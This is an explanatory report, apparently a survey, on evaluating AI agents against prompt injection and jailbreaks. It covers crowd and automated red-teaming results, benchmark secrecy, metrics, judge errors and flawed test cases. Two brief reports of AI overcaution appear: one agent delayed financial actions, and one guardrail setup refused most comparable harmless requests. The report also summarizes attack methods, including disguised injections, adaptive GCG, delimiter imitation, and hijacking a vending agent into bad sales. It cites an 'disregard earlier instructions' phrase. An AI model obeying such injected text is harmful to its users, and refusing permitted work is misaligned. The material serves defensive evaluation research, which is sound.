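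Gray Swan's participants could try an injection, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. They also saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each.

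Prize rules also affect the results. Nasr and colleagues gave each successful injection 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and anyone could take over the $200 prize with a shorter text. This kept people working on challenges that were already solved, but it also makes the share of successful submissions hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% succeeded with the filter PromptGuard in place. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, or attackers may have already learned what worked. Either explanation is more likely than the filter having helped them.

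### A crowd against one program

Participants found 265 successful injections against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Nasr and colleagues could also compare people with their automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

A scenario counted as a human success if anyone in the crowd of participants got through, whereas the automated search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

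Pooling different attackers helps even when they are all programs. Jain and colleagues had three language models attack Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model found 24 distinct successful inputs, and the three together found 53, though with three times as many attempts.

The 100% figure is also hard to reconcile with some of the study's detailed results. For example, the success rate against GPT-5 in one travel challenge was 0.0%, both with and without a filter. Nasr and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which might come from rounding or from the competition's stricter rule that the agent also had to complete the user task.

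A newer automated attacker did far better than human red-teamers in a comparison by OpenAI. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI made an internal copy of the Gray Swan scenarios and used GPT-5.1 as the target. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. OpenAI had trained it on different scenarios, so it had not simply learned these. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made. GPT-5.1 also joined the public competition only for its last wave, so if the human figure comes from that competition, people had less time to attack it.

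Even so, testers can no longer assume that people will outdo the best automated attackers. But most defense developers can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal. Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic researchers spend some time attacking their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to do the same.

### New attacks on held-out tasks

A smaller test from January 2025 shows how much a model's apparent robustness can depend on being tested with old attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

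In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the team developed new injections on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then tested them on other workspace tasks it had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

In this case, held-out data kept the testers from overrating their attack, though it is usually used to keep developers from overrating a defense. An injection written for one request can exploit details of that request and fail on every other request, and attackers seldom know what the user will ask.

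The split divided user tasks from a single environment, so CAISI also tried the new attacks in the Slack, travel and banking environments. They succeeded there too, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

The same model faced the old and new attacks, so the 70-point difference shows how much testing with the old ones underestimated its vulnerability. The team did not run an automated search for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the new attacks' improvement came from human ingenuity.

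### What the Gray Swan competition found

In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, hijacking each of the 13 models at least once. Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios that Gray Swan used in a trial round.

These rates look small beside the 100% in the twelve-defense study because they measure success per attempt rather than per scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so 0.5% is about 60 successes, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Participants succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

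The concealment rule also lowers the attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about half of those. Under AgentDojo's definition, which doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user, the model's attack success rate would have been nearly twice as high.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended. Participants would probably have found more if it had run longer.

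Dziemian and colleagues then tested how well attacks transfer between models. They replayed 2,679 successful injections against the 13 models and two others. The 44 injections that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The injections that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

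Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a robust model exploits a weakness that most models share. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the pattern may also arise because some of the injections that beat Opus 4.5 started as attacks on weaker models.

Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a setting where this was less of a problem, because each attacking program worked on one target at a time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weaker of the two. Only 6 of 114 replays succeeded when attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro were run against GPT-5.4. The exact rates are uncertain because the 36 replays came from only 12 original attacks and the 114 from only 38, with each attack run three times.

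Attacks collected on weak models are a poor test of a strong model, which fits what Hofer and colleagues found when they replayed attacks on GPT-5.

Some attacks needed very little adaptation to work across scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical injections worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such groups, four of which each came from a single participant. A competition's result may therefore depend on whether a few especially skilled people enter.

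### Why testers hide or replace their tests

When a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. They can also tune a system to the test's scenarios without seeing the exact attacks. AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition that Lambda ran with UC Berkeley in spring 2026, provides an example.

Teams submitted programs to attack and defend agents. All the programs used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences in score came from the teams' designs. Teams practiced on 10 development scenarios. The organizers then scored the programs on 21 held-out scenarios, in more than 18,000 contests between an attacker and a defender.

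According to Lambda, two of the roughly 20 teams moved by 13 or more places between the two rankings. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and chose an attack specialized for it, while the team that rose had used a general set of techniques without trying to identify the scenario. Two teams are not much evidence, but their results fit the explanation.

Jain and colleagues have since released the 21 scenarios, along with the code and records of the competition. Other researchers can now repeat the measurements, but developers can also train on the scenarios. A good score from a later model therefore will not show that it can handle unfamiliar scenarios.

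Gray Swan replaces its test instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and current models for each round. These changes keep the test current but make progress harder to measure, because a lower ASR in a later round may mean that the models are more robust or that the scenarios are harder to attack.

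MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, keeps much of its jailbreak test secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. The benchmark does not cover prompt injection, but its designers faced the same choice about what to publish as designers of prompt-injection tests.

| Public | Available only to authorized reviewers |
|---|---|
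| The broad categories of attack | The particular attacks, their prompts and their code |
| An overall grade for each model | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
| The judge's scoring rubric and measured error rates | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

The secrecy is incomplete because the 264 harmful requests that the attacks disguise come from a public set. MLCommons plans to use a private set in future versions. It tested only open-weight models, partly to control what happened to the prompts, since a company that hosts its own model could keep a copy of every test prompt it receives.

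A separate rule bars MLCommons from testing any model that helped create the attacks. Attacks tuned on a model are likely to work unusually well against it, which would make it look weaker than its competitors.

MLCommons broke this rule once by mistake. One attack used the model Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the eight models under test. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after the test, kept the results and worked out the largest effect it could have had. Suppose that *R* is the share of the model's responses that broke the safety rules, averaged over 11 attacks of equal weight. The affected attack cannot have succeeded more than 100% of the time, so the average for the other ten is at least (11*R* − 1)/10. Removing that attack could therefore lower *R* by at most

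*R* − (11*R* − 1)/10 = (1 − *R*)/10.

If *R* were 40%, the reduction would be at most 6 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. But the calculation covers only the attack that Qwen2.5-7B helped write. They also used Qwen2.5-7B, with two other models, to choose the most effective settings for every attack, so the total bias could be larger.

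### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find and correct mistakes in a public test. CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before running its own test, then published the corrected version. MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it uses, so ordinary readers of its results could not have discovered the Qwen overlap if Maple and colleagues had not disclosed it.

MLCommons keeps complete records for authorized auditors and researchers. One member organization has reviewed the attack code. This is much better than no review, but MLCommons still decides who gets access.

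Gray Swan published the test environment and 95 injections that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. It gave each partner developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the US and UK institutes all the data. CAISI, the US institute, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests and to advise on future competitions.

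This arrangement keeps the most powerful injections away from criminals while letting developers fix their models. But the partner developers can train on the old injections, so these are no longer a held-out test for them. A competitor outside the arrangement could do worse on the same injections simply because it had never seen them.

The case for secrecy is strongest while a test is still in use. Afterwards, the organizers can release the scenarios and scoring code, as the AgentBeats team did, so that others can check the results. Releasing injections that still work on deployed agents is harder to justify, however old the test is.

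### What AI developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Attacks succeeded about once in 480 attempts, down from about once in 27. OpenAI also retired two older tests because recent models almost never failed them, and it ran an external test with Gray Swan.

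Outsiders cannot repeat the internal test because OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. The test may also not be fully independent, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, and a model may learn to resist this attacker in particular. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI dealt with the same problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

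OpenAI has also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that the attacks can work outside a benchmark, but one machine is not enough to estimate how often they would.

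In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the same system card for the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The level of risk this implies depends heavily on what the rate counts. If it counts individual attempts, 200 attempts would produce an average of 0.8 successes per scenario. If it counts scenarios, attacks succeeded in very few of them, even with 200 attempts at each.

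Anthropic tested prompt-injection robustness again for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card dates from September 2026. For the Gemini features in its Workspace office software, Google says it uses specialized teams of human attackers and internal and external programs for finding new attacks. Google published more detail in its 2025 study of Gemini, including the attack methods and separate results for each defense.

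External benchmarks such as Gray Swan's make it easier to compare models from different companies, because someone other than the developer designs the test. They are not fully independent, since developers help pay for the competitions and receive data from them. The public competition in late 2025 also tested models without their providers' filters, so its results may not reflect how secure the finished products are. Gray Swan's latest competition, a three-week bug bounty that Reflection and other developers are sponsoring, targets agents as companies deploy them.

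## Measuring attack success and the cost of a defense

A tester can choose attacks well and still report a misleading number. Jia and colleagues re-tested several published defenses in 2025 and found problems with how the developers had measured both attack success and usefulness.

### One injected prompt

The StruQ and SecAlign papers measure attack success mainly with one injected prompt, which tells the model to print a fixed phrase. They report that GCG, a gradient-based search, succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% of the time against SecAlign. But a model can learn to ignore that request and still obey other injected requests.

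Jia and colleagues paired many user tasks with many injected tasks. One of their two benchmarks, OpenPromptInjection, draws both from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. They built the other, MMLU-PI, from multiple-choice questions. Their measure is the attack success value:

ASV = (1/|*T*|) Σ *U*(*f*(*p*ₜ ‖ *z* ‖ *p*ₑ), *r*ₑ).

Here *T* is the set of test cases, *f* is the model, *p*ₜ is the user's prompt, *p*ₑ is the injected prompt, and *z* is the text the attacker puts between them. *U* scores how well the response matches *r*ₑ, the correct response to the injected prompt. The metric is a value rather than a rate because responses to some tasks, such as summarization, can earn partial scores.

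These results are for Llama 3 8B. The template combines several known tricks, and the adaptive version of GCG also imitates the markers that the two defenses use to separate instructions from data.

| Benchmark | Defense | Template | GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | None | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenPromptInjection | StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| OpenPromptInjection | SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
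| MMLU-PI | None | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI | StruQ | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI | SecAlign | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Unmodified GCG did far better than the developers had reported, so most of the discrepancy came from the choice of injected prompts, not from adapting the attack. But the GCG results are imprecise because they come from only 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second.

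Jia and colleagues also treat the template's ASVs of 0.10 and 0.14 on MMLU-PI as evidence against the defenses, but coincidence could explain both. A model that ignores the injection and gets the user's question wrong will sometimes pick the letter the attacker wanted. The StruQ model gets about 65% of these questions wrong. If a third of its wrong answers matched the attacker's letter, its ASV would be about 0.22 even if no injection succeeded.

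An ASV should also be compared with the model's score on the same kinds of task without an attack. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source. The template reached ASVs of 0.68 and 0.75, and the model scored 0.71 and 0.73 without an attack, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as it did its users' tasks.

### Relative and absolute utility

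The developers of StruQ and SecAlign judged usefulness by win rate, the share of prompts on which a strong language model prefers the defended model's response to a reference model's:

win rate = (1/|*P*|) Σ *I*(*f*_d(*p*), *f*_u(*p*), *p*),

where *P* is the set of prompts, *f*_d is the defended model, *f*_u is the reference model, and *I* is 1 if the defended model's response is better and 0 otherwise. Their reference was davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models had similar win rates against it, so the developers concluded that the defenses preserved usefulness. But two models can both beat a weak opponent while differing from each other, or do equally well because both are poor.

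When Jia and colleagues used the undefended Llama model as the reference, StruQ won 21.6% of comparisons and SecAlign 36.4%. Two equally good models would each win about half. They also measured absolute utility, the average score against known correct answers:

absolute utility = (1/|*PR*|) Σ *U*(*f*(*p*), *r*),

where *PR* is a set of prompts *p* with correct responses *r*. On OpenPromptInjection it fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. On MMLU-PI it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 and 0.34.

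SecAlign had the better win rate but the lower absolute utility, so which defense appears to reduce performance more depends on the measure. A developer who reports only one measure can choose the one that makes their defense look better.

Absolute scores can also mislead if the scoring program marks correct answers wrong. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes another training defense, includes a manual check of 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model solved and the defended model apparently did not. Only four involved a real reasoning error. In 20, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, and in 10 the model did not finish its answer properly. The other 12 answers were correct, but the program failed to extract them or rejected their format. A user would notice the first three kinds of failure but might not notice the last.

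### Detectors and false alarms

Developers of detectors often report AUC, which covers every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = (1/|*X*|) Σ *D*(*x*),

FNR = (1/|*X*_c|) Σ (1 − *D*(*x* ‖ *z* ‖ *p*ₑ)).

*D* is 1 if the detector flags a text and 0 if it does not, *X* is a set of clean texts, and *X*_c is a set of clean texts paired with injected prompts. Using the template attack, they found:

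| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

PromptGuard caught every attack by flagging nearly everything. The AUC of 1.00 in Attention Tracker's last row is consistent with the row's other figures, because it means only that some threshold would separate the attacks from the clean texts. Attention Tracker used a different threshold, and finding a better one would have required labeled attacks from the same benchmark. An adaptive attack then raised Attention Tracker's false negative rate to between 66% and 100%, and every injection that evaded it also made the model give the attacker's answer.

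Even low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because injections are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one document in 1,000 contains an injection, and that a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. For 100,000 documents, the counts are:

| | Injected | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of documents with an injection, the share of correct alarms is

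π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

In a test set with equal numbers of injected and harmless documents, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the example, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

The effect of false alarms on users depends on what the filter does with flagged text. If it deletes the text, 999 harmless documents lose content. If it asks a person to check, ten of every eleven alarms waste that person's time, and Jia and colleagues warn that people will eventually abandon such a system. Agents also read several documents per task. If false alarms are independent, a task with 20 harmless documents has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

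### Credit for resistance

A defense can only prevent attacks that would have succeeded without it. On an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's attack template succeeded in only one of Ma and colleagues' 389 cases, so no defense could have prevented more than one attack. A defense's effect is therefore the difference in attack success rate with and without it, measured on the same cases.

The base model's low ASR may partly reflect inaction. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests converting text to images as a defense, also reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. The agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. To reduce these delays, the experimenters told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

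An agent can also appear to resist an injection that it never read. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four small open-weight models on 36 AgentDojo tasks, and the injected text reached the model in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs (42%). If an attack succeeds in 10% of all those runs, it succeeds in about 24% of the runs in which the agent reads it. The 10% measures the risk to users of that agent, and the 24% how well the agent resists injections. If a weak agent often fails to open the right file, the first rate will fall even though the second stays the same.

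Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, asked how much of the refusing in a guarded system comes from the guardrail, a filter placed in front of the model. They studied harmful requests from users, not prompt injections. When their guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never runs, so they could count its blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They tested one text-only guardrail with two open-weight models, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack:

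| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row cannot occur in practice, because a deployed guardrail never receives the plain version of an encoded request. But a tester can create it by accident if the benchmark stores both versions and the test program passes the plain one to the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues found several public test programs whose data format made this mistake easy, though they did not find a published result that it had inflated.

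The guardrail's share of refusals overstates its effect, because it acts first and its share includes requests the model would have refused anyway. In the middle row, it blocked 28 to 30 requests in 100, but installing it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points. To measure the effect, the tester also has to run the model without the guardrail.

The same comparison is needed for harmless requests. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score in the study refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

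### Repeated attempts

Language models do not always respond the same way, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. CAISI tested this with five injection tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, sending out a two-factor login code, sending personalized phishing emails, and stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times and counted it as a success if it worked at least once.

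Had every attempt been independent with a 57% chance of success, the result would have been

1 − 0.43²⁵,

which falls short of 100% by less than one in a billion. The chance of success must therefore vary greatly between cases. If case *i* has a success rate of *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of *n* cases that succeed at least once in *k* attempts is

*A*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ].

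Five invented tasks with attack success rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0% reproduce CAISI's result. The average for a single attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first four tasks and will never succeed on the fifth, so the average rises to about 80%. Repeated attempts help an attacker most on tasks where each attempt has a low but real chance of success, and those tasks look safe when tested only once.

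The variation also makes it hard to predict the effect of thousands of attempts from a few. For a single case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average of this chance over many cases shrinks much more slowly because attacks on the hardest cases keep failing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings, from mathematics problems and jailbreaks, that −log *A*ₖ falls roughly as a power of *k*. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak results follow a clean power law, but also attributes their shape to differences between prompts. A forecast therefore depends on how many cases have success rates close to zero, which a few attempts can't measure well.

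Testers also need to say which runs they counted. Hofer and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5 had an ASR of 4.7% and succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of task pairs. Four attempts at 4.7% can produce a success in at most 18.8% of pairs, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs or different ways of scoring them.

An average also gives every injection task the same weight, regardless of how much harm it could do. In CAISI's test, the malicious script task often succeeded and could let an attacker take over the user's computer. File theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

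### What zero successes can establish

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the true success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a test would find no successes one time in twenty. For *n* independent cases, it is the *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

If no attack succeeds in 40 test cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 7%. If none succeeds in the 629 cases of the original AgentDojo, the limit is about 0.5%.

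The second figure is too optimistic because AgentDojo's cases are not independent. The 629 cases share 27 injection tasks, and a static test typically uses one template for all of them. If a model recognizes the template in one case, it will probably recognize it in others. In the extreme case where the outcome depends only on the injection task, the test has 27 independent cases and the limit is about 10%.

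The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of cases per injection task, here about 23, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 629 cases to about 195 and raises the limit to 1.5%. A tester who sees no successes can't estimate the correlation from that test, since every outcome is the same. And none of these limits applies to a different template, let alone to an attacker who searches for better wording.

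A comparison between two defenses is less certain than a single rate, because both rates have errors. In the PIPETTE study, the two retrained models were hijacked on 19 and 11 of 40 tasks. Treating these results as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 41 percentage points for the difference. Because both models faced the same tasks, a paired comparison could give a narrower interval. To handle related cases, Shahriyar and colleagues resample whole tasks, keeping all versions of each task together, and see how much the result changes.

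The average ASR also depends on the number of cases in each environment. Of the 949 cases in the newer AgentDojo, 560 (59%) are in the office workspace, where Ma and colleagues found that agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The overall ASR may therefore be low even when the ASR in banking or Slack is much higher.

### Judges that make mistakes

Wang and colleagues compared five benchmarks, and four of them, including AgentDojo, rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks. These checks are hard to fool but coarse. For example, an agent that opens a private file on the attacker's orders and then sends it to a mistyped address may count as having resisted the attack.

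Other tests need a judge that can interpret text, usually another model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. The human majority judged about 270 of the responses harmful. The last column below shows the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from its precision and recall.

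| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The responses are the same in every row, so a developer could appear to cut attack success from 53% to 3% just by changing the judge. The three language models used as judges are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better judges may disagree less.

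Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. The full correction also needs the recall:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

For Qwen2.5-7B, correcting for precision alone lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from the human figure. Gao acknowledges that this simpler correction does not help with low recall.

Irrelevant wording can also change a verdict. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response, the three language models reversed 39–88% of their correct verdicts. The HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%, but a gradient-based attack that used its weights succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

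Errors by the judge accumulate when an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. If a tester makes up to 100 attempts per case and stops at the first apparent success, the tester has a 63% chance of recording a success even if every response is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in jailbreak tests. In one comparison, the attack that used the most sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

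The same study found that automated judges did little better than chance on responses produced under attack. The sample was difficult because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. When an attack is attempted repeatedly, the study recommends collecting several apparent successes per case instead of stopping at the first.

These studies concern jailbreaks, where judges must decide whether text is harmful. Judging success is less of a problem for most agent benchmarks, because it is easier to check whether an action occurred, such as money reaching an attacker's account. It is more of a problem when the attacker wants to change what the agent tells the user.

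### Faults in the test cases

Faulty test cases can make results misleading even when the judge is correct. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found two kinds of fault in AgentDojo that lower utility under attack. In some cases, the injection replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so the agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker. In others, the check is too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the check requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sends the right summary and one other message fails.

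After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these faults, undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The original benchmark had counted failures caused by the test itself as effects of the attacks. Such faults also make defenses look more alike than they are, because no defense can restore a bill that the benchmark has overwritten.

They found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. The benchmark added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the agent could choose from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark's utility score was also unreliable, because an agent could get full marks by calling every available tool.

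Shahriyar and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a change to the test case alters the user's task. A note in an invoice that asks the agent to pay someone else is an attack, but if the tester changes the invoice's official payee, an agent that pays the new payee may be doing its job. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, one slot for injected text is also a channel's identifier. When the researchers added text to every slot, a saved correct solution failed in 40 of 132 cases because its tool calls no longer pointed to the original channel. The solution worked in every case once they protected the identifier.

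The attacks in a benchmark can still be weak after its cases are corrected. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested their own defense, the Sanitizer, which uses a language model to rewrite each tool output and remove injections. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% on AgentDojo's standard template, and clean utility fell from 83% to 74%. They then attacked it on AgentDojo's Slack suite in three stages, using each new stage only on cases where the previous one had failed. The existing attack never succeeded. New hand-written templates that disguised the injection as harmless information succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an adaptive attacker with information about the defense succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total ASR of 30%.

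## What published defense papers leave out

Developers choose how to test their own defenses, and their papers differ a good deal in what they report. The five papers compared here were chosen because their defenses are well known and other researchers have re-tested them. This sample is too small and selective to show how common each omission is across the field. It also can't show whether better testing goes with a stronger defense, because later attacks got past all five.

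*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduces Microsoft's method of marking outside text. *StruQ* (2024) describes the trained model that keeps instructions and data in separate channels. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) presents the first version of the filter later published as *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting an ordinary language model to find and delete injected passages before the agent reads the text. The fifth paper is the 2026 revision of Meta-SecAlign.

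| | Spotlighting | StruQ | InjecGuard | PromptArmor | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material held out | Not reported | Instructions, injected instructions and fake delimiters | Two whole datasets; one dataset by row only | Not reported for the prompt; memorization test for GPT-4.1 | All test attacks and all agent tasks |
| Attack types absent from training | No training; variants of one attack | Most of the 12 types tested | Not reported | No training; four templates | Several, including GCG |
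| Attacker's knowledge | The whole system prompt, but only in discussion | The prompt and its format | Not reported | Feedback from the defended agent; white-box attacks excluded | The prompt and its format; also the weights for GCG |
| Attack designed for or optimized on the defense | Discussed, results not reported | Look-alike delimiters, TAP and GCG | Not reported | One automated attack | GCG |
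| Utility or false positives | Four language benchmarks | One benchmark | Accuracy on three sets of harmless inputs | False positives and utility under attack; clean utility not reported | Eight benchmarks |
| Repeats or intervals | Not reported | Standard error for utility only | Not reported | Not reported | 95% intervals |

Li and Liu released their code and training data, and Chen and colleagues released code, model weights and the logs of their AgentDojo runs. The spotlighting and PromptArmor papers don't link to any code. A drawback of openness for developers is that it makes their mistakes easier to find. Liu could measure the overlap between PIGuard's training data and BIPIA only because the data was public.

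### Tests that cover too little

Hines and colleagues measured attack success on 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variants of one attack that tells the model to reply with a single keyword. They chose a keyword because it makes success easy to verify. StruQ's developers mostly used one similar goal on 208 text samples, and Chen and colleagues used the same goal for their only optimized attack. Jia and colleagues' re-test of StruQ and SecAlign showed how much testing with a single goal can miss.

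A narrow test also missed a severe fault in SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. Its developers had reported almost no loss of usefulness. Chen and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on SecAlign, later applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo. The agent completed only 6.2% of the user tasks, compared with 59.8% without SecAlign training, so its attack success rate of 0% means little.

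They traced much of the problem to the training examples, in which the injection always came at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read. At the start of an AgentDojo task, that instruction is the user's request, so the model often returned an empty answer. Li and colleagues found the same reliance on position in their study of surface cues. A single test on agent tasks would have exposed the fault in the original method.

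Data Sentinel also did much worse on a different benchmark. Its developers measured a false negative rate of at most 7% on short language tasks. When Shi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo as a comparison for PromptArmor, it missed 48.8% of the tool outputs that contained an injection. The attacks used four hand-written templates, none adapted to Data Sentinel. Three of PromptArmor's developers had also worked on Data Sentinel, so they presumably knew how to set it up.

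*StruQ* contains a third example. The team behind the BIPIA benchmark had also trained a defense, which *StruQ* tests on both BIPIA's cases and its own. A simple attack that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded 5% of the time on BIPIA's cases, down from 39% without the defense, but 54% of the time on StruQ's cases, down from 67%. StruQ's developers suspect that BIPIA's model learned to ignore the kinds of instruction in BIPIA's attacks rather than instructions in data generally.

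### Adaptive tests that were too weak

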